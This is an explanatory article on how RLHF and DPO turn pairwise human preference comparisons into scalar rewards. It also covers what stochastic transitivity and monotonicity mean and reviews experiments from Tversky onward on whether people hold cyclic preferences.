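# Non-transitive and non-monotonic human preferences in AI alignment

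## How alignment methods turn comparisons into a score

A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then train it further so that its answers suit the people who use it. Much of this training relies on human preferences, collected by showing a person two answers to the same question and asking which is better. Preferences are non-transitive when they run in a circle, as when someone prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. They are non-monotonic, in the most familiar sense of the term, when more of a quality stops being better past some point, as when an answer grows too long. Both matter for AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, because the usual training methods assume that a single number for each answer explains which answer people choose.

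### What people compare

A preference comparison consists of a prompt, two language model responses and a record of which response someone chose. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and got two competent poems. Unlike a question about who holds a political office, the choice between the poems has no right answer, so a developer who wants better poems has to work from readers' choices.

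People could also rate each response on its own, say from 1 to 5. The modern preference for comparisons goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and took three to five seconds to say which showed better behaviour. In some domains, people found comparing clips easier than giving absolute scores, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning what they wanted. Contractors could also mark two clips as equally good or impossible to compare, and the researchers left the incomparable pairs out of the data.

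Work on language models still uses comparisons but collects them in different formats. Some interfaces offer a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", although developers usually reduce the answer to a plain choice before training. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's early InstructGPT models, each labeler ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Pairs taken from one ranking can never contain a cycle, even if the labeler would have given cyclic answers when judging each pair separately.

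### Fitting a reward to the choices

InstructGPT also set the pattern for reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A team of about 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the developers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked responses, and the developers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Finally, the developers trained the language model to produce responses that get a high score from the reward model. The language model in this last step is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to each prompt.

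The reward model cannot simply reproduce the choices, because people disagree. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The standard remedy is a formula for the probability of a choice, the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also serves to rank sports teams from match results. Write r(A) for the reward of response A. Then

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

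where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at z = 0. Equal rewards give an even chance. The reward difference also equals the log-odds of the choice, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that a person chooses A. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other.

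The predictions depend only on the differences between rewards. Adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary. InstructGPT's developers set it so that the labelers' own demonstrations scored zero on average. Multiplying every reward by 10 does change the predictions, because a larger difference means that people are expected to choose the higher-scoring response more often.

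Fitting means adjusting the reward model until the observed choices become as probable as possible. For one comparison, the quantity to minimise is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is 0.31 when the chosen response's reward is 1 higher than the rejected response's, 0.69 when the rewards are equal, and 1.31 when the chosen response's reward is 1 lower. The gradient on the two rewards is largest when the rejected response scores much higher than the chosen one, and it shrinks as the chosen response's lead grows.

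*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out specific assumptions about labelers that lead to this formula. Every response has one fixed, true value. Each labeler sees that value plus a personal bias for that response, and picks whichever response comes out higher. The difference between a labeler's biases for the two responses follows a logistic distribution across labelers. Under these assumptions, each labeler is perfectly consistent, and all the apparent noise comes from sampling different labelers. The formula also follows if the values are fixed and the noise lies in the act of comparing, so a good fit would not show which account is correct.

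The data are also much sparser than in sport. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public chatbot leaderboard, which ranks 130 models using more than 1.7 million comparisons. In a typical alignment dataset, each response appears in only one comparison. A reward model can score new responses only because it applies what it has learned about features of the text to other responses. If people compared A with B but neither with C, the data cannot show whether the three form a cycle, and the formula fills in the missing comparisons.

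### Training the policy, with and without a separate reward

Once the reward model exists, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximise

average reward − β × (distance from the reference policy).

The reference policy is normally the model before this step. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets its weight. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards odd text that the reward model has never seen and scores wrongly. The policy that solves this problem exactly multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

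Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards 2, 1 and 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. With β = 1, the best policy produces A 67% of the time, B 24% and C 9%. With β = 0.5, the share of A rises to 87%. The policy therefore depends on the gaps between the rewards as well as their order.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, runs this solution backwards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, observed that if a reward determines its best policy, the policy also reveals the reward:

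r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + constant,

where π(y) is the probability of response y under the policy and π_ref(y) its probability under the reference. The constant is the same for every response to a given prompt. It is very hard to compute, since it involves a sum over all possible responses, but Bradley–Terry uses only differences and the constant cancels. In the three-response example with β = 1, the log-ratios come to 0.69, −0.31 and −1.31, which are the original rewards 2, 1 and 0 shifted down by 1.31.

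Putting the log-ratios into the Bradley–Terry loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))).

Developers can minimise this loss directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or sampling new responses during training. DPO still contains a reward, which is the log-ratio. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, this form can express any reward that Bradley–Terry allows, up to the constant that does not affect the comparisons. DPO relies on the same assumptions about people as Bradley–Terry. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) makes the same point about both methods and adds that a scalar reward puts all responses into a single order.

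Several later methods change the loss but still give each response a single score. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes how identity preference optimization (IPO), for example, replaces the logistic loss with a squared one but applies it to the same difference of log-ratios.

RLHF is now only one part of a model's post-training. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) places preference training between instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. Many popular DPO datasets now contain choices made by a strong language model instead of a person. The same formula turns both kinds of choices into scores.

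### Why a single score forces transitivity

If A, B and C again have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the gap between A and B is 1, so the predicted rate of choosing A over B is σ(1) = 0.73. The gap between B and C is also 1, so the predicted rate of choosing B over C is the same. The gap between A and C is 2, so the predicted rate of choosing A over C is σ(2) = 0.88.

The score gap between A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, so the log-odds add up to 1 + 1 = 2. Under this formula, any two of the rates determine the third.

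Bradley–Terry rules out cycles for the same reason. Under the model, people choose A over B more than half the time exactly when r(A) is greater than r(B). If majorities favoured A over B, B over C and C over A, the rewards would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. When real choices form a cycle, no set of rewards can reproduce them, so the fitted rewards only approximate them.

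*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) sets out the classical version of this condition for choices without noise. Preferences must be complete, meaning that a person can compare any two options, and transitive. A reward represents such preferences if it always gives the preferred option the higher number. When choices are noisy, transitivity has weaker and stronger forms, and the additive rule for log-odds requires more than the absence of cycles.

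### Three meanings of "monotonic"

"Monotonic" describes something that only ever moves in one direction, and writers on alignment apply the word to three different things.

A preference is monotone in an attribute, such as length or detail, if more of it is always at least as good when everything else stays the same. The Bradley–Terry formula works with both monotone and non-monotone rewards, so whether a method builds in monotonicity depends on how its developers parameterise the reward. A reward that equals a fixed weight times the number of words can only rise with length or only fall. A neural network can learn a reward that, for example, rises up to 200 words and falls afterwards.

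A choice rule is monotone if the probability of choosing a response depends only on the reward difference and rises with it. Every Bradley–Terry method is monotone because the logistic function always rises. Economists call such rules Fechnerian and use "utility" for reward. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) defines a Fechnerian rule as one in which the choice probability is an increasing function F of the utility difference. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) adds that F should be strictly increasing, and symmetric so that the probabilities of choosing A and B sum to 1.

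Other functions can replace the logistic curve. If labelers' biases differ by a standard normal amount, the result is Thurstone's model. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 then give rates of 0.84 for the first response over the second, 0.84 for the second over the third, and 0.98 for the first over the third. Christiano and colleagues used another variant, which assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so no predicted rate could go above 95% or below 5%. All of these rules exclude cycles, whatever the curve, because they give each response a single reward and predict that the response with the higher reward is preferred more than half the time.

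Sun and colleagues argue that the exact curve hardly matters for finding good responses. A reward model that is correct up to a monotone transformation keeps the true order of responses but distorts the distances between their scores, so it still identifies the best response when a developer generates several and keeps the top one. The argument is weaker for a policy trained under a KL penalty, because the policy's probabilities depend on those distances.

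An update is monotone if adding a vote to the training data never lowers the score or probability that the favored response has after training. Bradley–Terry does not guarantee monotonicity, because monotonicity depends on the training procedure and on how responses share parameters. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a weaker requirement, that the vote should not shrink the chosen response's lead over the rejected one. The loss depends only on that lead, which can grow even while both scores fall.

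Transitivity and monotonicity are separate assumptions, and either can fail while the other holds. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) includes a transitivity condition among its axioms for preference models but treats monotonicity in an option's features as an extra assumption that suits only some domains. A reader who likes answers of about 200 words, and likes them less the further they are from that length, has transitive preferences that are not monotonic in length. Preferences can also be monotonic but not transitive. Suppose a reader scores responses for accuracy, clarity and brevity and prefers whichever response scores higher on at least two of them. Raising a score never hurts a response, but if A scores 3, 1 and 2, B scores 2, 3 and 1, and C scores 1, 2 and 3, the reader prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

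## What it means for noisy choices to be transitive

Someone who compares the same two responses on two different days may choose differently the second time. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, noted that such reversals happen even when nothing relevant seems to have changed, and that most of economic theory ignored them. The ordinary definition of transitivity also does not account for them, because it assumes that a person either prefers A to B or does not.

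Davidson and Marschak considered several ways of handling reversals. A theorist can call every reversal a mistake, argue that the two occasions involved different options, or read every reversal as indifference. But under the last reading, people would probably turn out to be indifferent between almost everything. Davidson and Marschak instead replaced "this person prefers A to B" with P(A over B), the probability that the person picks A when forced to choose. Transitivity then becomes a restriction on P(A over B), P(B over C) and P(A over C). Theorists have proposed several such restrictions, and the same data can satisfy one and violate another.

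A choice probability can also describe a group. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) points out that a 60% share for A could mean that each person picks A 60% of the time, or that 60% of the group always picks A and the rest never do. Typical alignment datasets are too sparse to distinguish these cases. The definitions below apply to both, but a violation may mean something different in each.

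### Weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity

Three of the conditions apply when people choose A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time. They differ in how often people must then choose A over C.

- Weak stochastic transitivity: at least half the time.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity: at least as often as the smaller of the other two rates.
- Strong stochastic transitivity: at least as often as the larger of the other two rates.

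Each condition must hold for every set of three options, however they are labeled. If the first two rates are 0.6 and 0.8, the third must be at least 0.5 under the weak condition, 0.6 under the moderate one and 0.8 under the strong one. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) uses a slightly stricter moderate condition, in which the third rate must exceed the smaller of the first two unless all three are equal. No finite dataset can distinguish the two versions.

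The weak condition holds exactly when majority choices are transitive. It doesn't depend on how large the majorities are, so a 51% majority counts the same as a 99% majority. He and Natenzon therefore consider it too permissive. People could choose A over B and B over C 95% of the time, but A over C only 51% of the time, and still satisfy it.

The strong condition has the opposite problem. He and Natenzon retell an old example, credited to the statistician L. J. Savage, about a child who cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shop owner then brings out an identical bicycle with a bell added. The child always picks the bicycle with the bell over the plain one, but still hesitates between either bicycle and the pony. Here P(bell over plain) = 1 and P(plain over pony) = 0.5, so strong stochastic transitivity would require the child to choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony every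 time. The same could happen with two responses that answer a question in very different ways. Correcting a typo in one would decide the choice between its old and new versions but hardly affect the choice between the two approaches.

He and Natenzon proved that moderate stochastic transitivity corresponds exactly to a formula that allows for such cases:

P(A over B) = F((u(A) − u(B)) / d(A, B)).

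Here u is the value of an option, F is an increasing function, and d measures how different the two options are. A larger d moves the choice probability closer to one half, because very different options are harder to compare. d must behave like a distance, so that going directly from A to C is never longer than going through B. Without that requirement, the formula corresponds exactly to the weak condition. If every pair of options is equally far apart, the formula depends only on the difference in value, which is the form that alignment methods use.

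### The two advisors

All three conditions can give the wrong result when a person's preferences change from one occasion to the next. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) explain this in *Transitivity of Preferences* with a story about two academic advisors.

Jim, a doctoral student, lets his advisor choose between two places for each of their meetings. Over 30 offers of each pair, the advisor chooses the alumni center (A) over the business library (B) 20 times, the library over the coffee shop (C) 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni center 20 times. The rates for A over B, B over C and A over C are therefore 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. These rates violate even weak stochastic transitivity, and Jim begins to doubt that his advisor is rational. He considers switching to Bob's advisor, whose rates are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7.

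Jim's advisor always picks the place closer to where she has just taught. On Mondays she teaches next to the alumni center, and the order from nearest to farthest is A, B, C. On Wednesdays she teaches next to the library, and the order is B, C, A. On Fridays she teaches near the coffee shop, and the order is C, A, B. Two of the three orders put A ahead of B, two put B ahead of C, and two put C ahead of A. She follows a transitive ranking each day, and the apparent cycle comes from adding up the three days.

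Regenwetter and colleagues call this account of choice a mixture model. The chooser draws a transitive ranking afresh on each occasion, with some fixed probability for each ranking, and then follows it without error. P(A over B) is the total probability of the rankings that put A above B. The model places no limit on which rankings occur or how often, yet it still restricts the rates through the triangle inequality:

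P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

Any ranking that puts C above A must also put B above A or C above B, since otherwise the order would be A, B, C. The probability of C over A is therefore at most the probability of B over A plus the probability of C over B. Replacing each probability with 1 minus the probability of the opposite preference gives the inequality.

Bob's advisor fails this test, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1. If he is closer to B than to A 10% of the time, and closer to C than to B 10% of the time, he can be closer to C than to A at most 20% of the time. He would then have to choose A over C at least 80% of the time, wherever he taught, but he does so only 70% of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that, of the two advisors, only Bob's gives reason to doubt transitivity.

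That conclusion depends on the assumption that people follow their current ranking without error. Si shows that one person with the fixed ranking A, B, C could produce similar rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 if A and C were hard to compare. The same explanation works for Bob's advisor, who might always prefer A to C but misjudge that pair 30% of the time. The weak condition suits a person with one fixed ranking who makes mistakes on each pair less than half the time, while the triangle inequality suits a person whose ranking changes but who makes no mistakes. Neither condition implies the other, as the two advisors show.

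*Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007) states the inequality in a form that covers every labelling of the three options: P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) must lie between 1 and 2. A perfect cycle gives a sum of 3 in one direction or 0 in the other. The sum for Jim's advisor is exactly 2, the maximum for any mixture of transitive rankings.

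For up to five options, choice rates that satisfy the triangle inequality for every three options can always come from some mixture of rankings. With more options, further conditions apply, and their number grows quickly. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010) reports 910 inequalities for six options and 87,472 for seven.

### The condition behind Bradley–Terry

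The Bradley–Terry model's additive rule for log-odds is a more exact demand than any of these conditions:

log-odds(A over C) = log-odds(A over B) + log-odds(B over C).

Equivalently, Bradley–Terry requires the odds to multiply. If people choose A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1 for each pair, so the odds of A over C must be 16 to 1, a rate of about 94%. A rate of 90% or 97% would contradict the model. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) expresses the same condition in terms of scores. Preference data fit Bradley–Terry exactly when every response has a positive score and the odds for each pair equal the ratio of the two scores. The reward is the logarithm of the score.

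He and Natenzon describe another equivalent condition, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proved in 1959. Under Bradley–Terry, if a person answers the three questions independently, the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A is as likely as the reverse cycle. With rates of 0.73, 0.73 and 0.88, each cycle occurs about 6% of the time, so about one set of answers in eight is cyclic even though the model holds exactly. A few cyclic answers are therefore not evidence against Bradley–Terry, which restricts only the underlying rates.

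If we replace the logistic curve with another strictly increasing function F, so that P(A over B) = F(r(A) − r(B)) and the probabilities of the two choices sum to 1, we lose the exact prediction but keep strong stochastic transitivity.

1. Equal rewards give an even chance, so F(0) = 1/2.
2. If P(A over B) and P(B over C) are both at least 1/2, then r(A) − r(B) and r(B) − r(C) are both at least 0.
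3. The difference r(A) − r(C) is the sum of these two, so it is at least as large as either.
4. Since F is increasing, P(A over C) is at least as large as P(A over B) and P(B over C).

If the first two rates are both above one half, both reward differences are positive, so the third rate must be strictly larger than either. He and Natenzon include this requirement in their definition of strong transitivity. With only three options, this strict version also guarantees that some increasing function of the reward difference fits the rates.

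With four or more options it no longer does. Davidson and Marschak add a requirement called the quadruple condition: if P(A over B) is at least P(C over D), then P(A over C) must be at least P(B over D). It follows from reward differences, because r(A) − r(B) ≥ r(C) − r(D) can be rearranged as r(A) − r(C) ≥ r(B) − r(D).

### Four sets of rates

The table applies each condition to four sets of rates, using the "at least" versions of the moderate and strong conditions. The triangle column gives P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C), which must not exceed 1 for the triangle condition to hold. The last column gives the rate of A over C that Bradley–Terry predicts from the other two rates.

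| A over B, B over C, A over C | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Triangle inequality | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds (1.00) | Fails (predicts 0.80) |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails (1.10) | Fails (predicts 0.99) |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds (0.80) | Fails (predicts 0.94) |
| 0.73, 0.73, 0.88 | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds (0.58) | Holds (predicts 0.88) |

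The third row passes strong stochastic transitivity as defined above but fails the strict version, so no strictly increasing function of a reward difference can produce it. If the last rate were 0.85 instead of 0.80, some such function would fit all three rates, but Bradley–Terry would still predict 0.94 for the last one.

Bradley–Terry implies strong stochastic transitivity, which implies moderate, which in turn implies weak. None of the reverse implications holds. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) gives the same order and puts Thurstone's model beside Bradley–Terry at the restrictive end.

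Moderate stochastic transitivity also implies the triangle inequality. If the third rate is at least the smaller of the other two, the sum of those two minus the third is at most the larger one, which cannot exceed 1. For up to five options, moderately transitive rates can therefore always come from a mixture of rankings. With six options they sometimes cannot, as an example from He and Natenzon shows. Bradley–Terry rates can come from such a mixture for any number of options, because adding suitable independent noise to each reward produces a ranking on every draw.

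The conditions also differ in how much they rule out. If every combination of three rates between 0 and 1 counts equally, weak stochastic transitivity allows 3/4 of the combinations and the triangle inequality allows 2/3, according to *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*. By the same measure, the moderate condition allows 1/2 and the strong condition 1/4. The combinations that Bradley–Terry allows make up a share of zero, because any two rates determine the third. Real data will therefore almost never fit Bradley–Terry perfectly, so it should be judged by how far the rates are from its prediction.

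### What a violation can and cannot show

A violation of strong stochastic transitivity is weak evidence of inconsistent people. Si discusses an experiment on snacks in which participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks only 61% of the time. Strong transitivity would require at least 84% for the last pair. Yet four groups of people with fixed rankings would produce exactly these rates:

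- 58% rank KitKat first, then M&M's, then Fruit Snacks.
- 23% rank Fruit Snacks first, then KitKat, then M&M's.
- 16% rank Fruit Snacks first, then M&M's, then KitKat.
- 3% rank KitKat first, then Fruit Snacks, then M&M's.

Labelers who disagree about what makes a good response could break the strong condition in the same way, even if each of them were perfectly consistent.

This possibility is easy to overlook because writers use "random utility model" in both a narrow and a broad sense. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests language models' choices against strong stochastic transitivity, on the grounds that all random utility models satisfy it. Bradley–Terry and the standard form of Thurstone's model do satisfy it; they add independent noise from the same distribution to each option's fixed reward. In the broad sense, however, a random utility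 model is any mixture of rankings, and such a mixture can violate even weak stochastic transitivity, as the mixture for Jim's advisor does. The violations that the paper found in every model and dataset it tested therefore count against a single reward with simple noise, but they do not rule out a mixture of transitive rankings.

Morrison's *Testable Conditions for Triads of Paired Comparison Choices* (1963) compared 42 choice models and suggested testing weak stochastic transitivity together with the triangle inequality. Even failing both tests does not prove that anyone has cyclic preferences. Si gives an example in which A is chosen over B at a rate of 0.65, B over C at 0.65, and A over C at 0.1. These rates fail both tests, but they can be the average of two weakly transitive people who make more errors on some pairs than on others. One has rates of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 and ranks the options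 C, A, B. The other has rates of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.1 and ranks them B, C, A. However, if a group's average rates for A over B, B over C and C over A sum to more than 2.5, at least one member must violate weak transitivity. At most two of these rates can exceed one half for a weakly transitive person, so their sum cannot exceed 2.5.

Passing the tests also proves little. Birnbaum and Gutierrez warn that the combined rates can satisfy both the weak condition and the triangle inequality even if many people have cyclic preferences. In an extreme case, half of a group always chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and the other half always chooses the reverse. Every combined rate is then 0.5, and Bradley–Terry fits perfectly with three equal rewards, although nobody has transitive preferences. Birnbaum and Gutierrez therefore recommend looking at each person's full pattern of answers and asking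 every question twice, so that reversals show how often people make errors. Experiments on individual preferences have used both this approach and tests of the combined rates.

When a study reports "intransitive" preferences, the first thing to check is which condition failed. If weak stochastic transitivity fails, no reward can rank the responses in agreement with every majority choice. If only a stronger condition fails, such a ranking exists, but reward differences cannot match all the choice rates. Standard RLHF and DPO assume Bradley–Terry, the strongest of these conditions. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) studied a weaker model that requires only strong stochastic transitivity. It found that this model could estimate choice probabilities at the same statistical rate as Bradley–Terry, although computing the best estimate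 is harder. The weaker model would still exclude the bicycle and pony example, which violates strong stochastic transitivity.

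## Whether individual people have cyclic preferences

If a group's choices form a cycle, a developer could still fit a separate reward to each member, but no reward can represent a single person whose preferences are cyclic. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) argued that utility theory, which requires transitivity, cannot describe people's preferences even approximately in many economic situations. May asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth, and 17 of them (27%) gave cyclic answers. Each student judged each pair only once, so some of the cycles may have come from a single careless answer.

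*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) lists seven experiments, including May's, none of which found a significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity. Tversky thought this was partly due to their designs. Most used many options and few repetitions, and then counted the cyclic triples. Morrison had pointed out that with many options, this count barely distinguishes the most cyclic chooser possible from a random one. Random choice makes a quarter of all triples cyclic on average, while the largest possible share with k options (for odd k) is (k + 1)/(4(k − 2)), which is 50% for five options but only 29% for 21. Tversky therefore used a few carefully chosen options and showed each pair many times.

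### Tversky's gambles

Each of the five gambles offered a chance of one prize and otherwise paid nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card showed a gamble's prize as a number but its chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Participants could easily see that $5.00 was more than $4.75, but could hardly tell 7/24 from 8/24. Tversky expected some of them to choose the larger prize when two gambles were adjacent in the table, and the better chance when the gambles were far apart. Anyone who did both would violate transitivity somewhere among gambles a to e.

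In a preliminary session, eighteen Harvard undergraduates judged the four neighbouring pairs and the pair of a and e three times each. Eight of them (44%) usually took the larger prize on at least three of the neighbouring pairs but usually chose e over a. Only these eight took part in the main experiment. Over five weekly sessions they judged each of the ten pairs 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. At the end of each session they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

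One participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15% of the time. Six of the eight had rates that violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the predicted direction. Tversky's statistical test rejected the condition for five of the eight tested, who made up 28% of the original 18. One participant explained afterwards that he had chosen by payoff when two gambles were close and by probability when they were far apart. Asked whether this might make his choices intransitive, he said "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

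The result depended on the spacing of the gambles. Tversky ran the preliminary test on 36 other students, using three sets of gambles. Thirteen (36%) met the criterion with the original set. Only six did when the steps in probability were twice as large, and eight when the steps in the prize shrank from 25 to 10 cents.

Cycles also appeared outside gambling. In Tversky's second experiment, 36 students chose between hypothetical college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Fifteen students passed a similar preliminary test, and Tversky then built a set of applicants for each of them, based on the smallest difference in ability that the student seemed to notice. Their choices were cyclic in 31% of triples, compared with the 20% expected if each student satisfied weak stochastic transitivity. Each student judged each pair only three times,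 so the experiment could not reliably show which students had cyclic preferences.

### Ignoring small differences or weighing all of them

One of the two mechanisms Tversky proposed is the lexicographic semiorder, in which a person compares the options on the most important attribute first. If they differ by more than some threshold, the person chooses by that attribute. Otherwise, the person ignores the difference and decides by the next attribute.

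Suppose someone looks at the chance of winning first and has a threshold of 2/24.

1. Gambles a and b differ by 1/24, which is below the threshold. The prize decides, and the person chooses a.
2. Gambles b and d differ by 2/24, which does not exceed the threshold. The prize decides again, and the person chooses b.
3. Gambles a and d differ by 3/24, which exceeds the threshold. The chance of winning decides, and the person chooses d.

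The person therefore prefers a to b, b to d, and d to a. Tversky suggests that people sometimes shop in a similar way. A buyer who plans to spend $2,089 on a basic car may accept power steering, then a radio, then power brakes, because each extra seems cheap next to the price of the car. The total reaches $2,593, and the buyer may then prefer the basic car to the one with all the extras.

The additive difference model needs no threshold. The person compares the options on one attribute at a time, judges how much each advantage or disadvantage matters, and adds up the results. Formally, x is preferred to y when

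φ₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + φ₂(u₂(x) − u₂(y)) + … > 0,

where uᵢ is the value of an option on attribute i, and the increasing function φᵢ converts a difference on that attribute into an advantage. A disadvantage counts exactly as much as an advantage of the same size.

To see how this produces a cycle, suppose we count differences between the gambles in steps down the table. The person values a prize advantage of n steps at 2.5n and an advantage of n steps in the chance of winning at n², so large differences in probability matter disproportionately. Between a and b, the larger prize is worth 2.5 and the better chance is worth 1, so the person chooses a. Between b and d, the prize is worth 5 and the chance 4, so the person chooses b. Between a and d, the prize is worth 7.5 and the chance 9, so the person chooses d. This is the same cycle as before, but here the person has used all the information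 about every pair.

Tversky proved that this model rules out cycles only under narrow conditions. With three or more attributes, every φ must be linear, meaning that doubling a difference always doubles its effect. With two attributes, the two functions must have the same shape, apart from a change of scale in the differences. With one attribute, cycles cannot occur. When all the functions are linear, the comparison reduces to subtracting one total score from another, which is the assumption behind a reward model.

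The way a choice is presented may therefore matter. Tversky expected people to score each option as a whole when the options appear one at a time, and to compare options attribute by attribute when the attributes appear one at a time. The second method can be easier, because comparing two candidates' intelligence is easier than combining one candidate's intelligence and emotional stability into a single value.

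### Doubts about Tversky's result

In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne found an error in Tversky's statistical test. Weak stochastic transitivity is a set of inequalities, and when someone's observed choice rates violate it, the closest rates that satisfy it lie on the boundary of the permitted region. Tversky had used the usual chi-square distribution, which does not hold there. With a corrected distribution, only one of the eight participants significantly violated the condition. The correction received little attention. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of Iverson and Falmagne's.

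Regenwetter and colleagues raised the objection that the story of the two advisors illustrates, and tested the choices of Tversky's eight participants against the triangle inequality instead. Six participants' choice rates violated it, but by the researchers' count only one participant's did so by enough to make chance an unlikely explanation.

They also object to forced choices between very similar gambles. Someone who is indifferent between two gambles will choose each about half the time, so chance can put several observed rates on the wrong side of one half and produce an apparent cycle.

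Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 University of Illinois students, without selecting anyone in advance. The students judged each pair 20 times in three sets of gambles. The first set was Tversky's, with prizes raised to between $22.40 and $28.00. In the second, all gambles had the same expected value, which should have made the choices harder. The third offered goods such as movie rentals and paperback books instead of cash. Only one student (6%) significantly violated the triangle inequality with Tversky's gambles. The same student did so with the equal-value gambles, and nobody did with the goods. A test that wrongly rejects transitivity 5% of the time would produce about one such result among 18 transitive people. In simulations with randomly chosen rates outside the permitted region, the test detected the violation 77% of the time, so low power probably does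 not explain the result.

### Separating errors from preferences

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agreed that the evidence for cycles was weak but rejected Regenwetter and colleagues' method. Their model assumes that people never make mistakes. But people lifting coins of 100 and 105 grams judge the lighter one to be heavier about 20% of the time, and people comparing gambles can also misread, misremember or miscalculate.

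Birnbaum instead favours a true-and-error model. Each person has a fixed set of true preferences within a block of trials, which may or may not be cyclic, and sometimes gives the wrong answer by mistake. The researcher asks every question twice within the block. If a share p of people truly prefer A to B, and the error rate for that question is e, then

P(A both times) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²,

P(two different answers) = 2e(1 − e).

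For example, if 18% of people change their answer, the error rate e is 10%, whatever their true preferences are. With three pairs of options, people can give eight combinations of answers, two of which are cyclic. The model estimates how many people truly hold each of the eight patterns, and how many cyclic answers result from mistakes.

Birnbaum and Gutierrez used this approach with 327 participants and versions of Tversky's gambles with prizes 100 times as large. They estimated that about 1% of the participants had truly cyclic preferences in the triple they analysed. Among the 183 most consistent participants, 77% had the same transitive ranking and 9% had the reverse ranking.

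The test of the triangle inequality relied on the assumption that separate answers are independent, which the same data contradict. On one question, 181 people chose the safer gamble both times, but only about 143 would be expected to do so if the two answers were independent. Some of this dependence reflects differences between people, but Birnbaum also found dependence within individuals in the Illinois data. For 15 of the 18 students, repetitions far apart in time resembled each other less than repetitions close together, which suggests that their preferences or their ways of choosing drifted during the experiment.

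This dependence could hide cycles as well as create them. Birnbaum gives an invented example of a person who answers three questions 200 times, choosing A over B about 80% of the time, B over C 60% and A over C 40%. These rates just satisfy the triangle inequality. But the person chooses A over B, B over C and C over A in the same repetition 71 times. If the answers were independent, this would happen about 55 times. In the best-fitting true-and-error model, the person's true preferences are cyclic 66% of the time. Nobody can run the same check on Tversky's participants, because only their overall rates survive.

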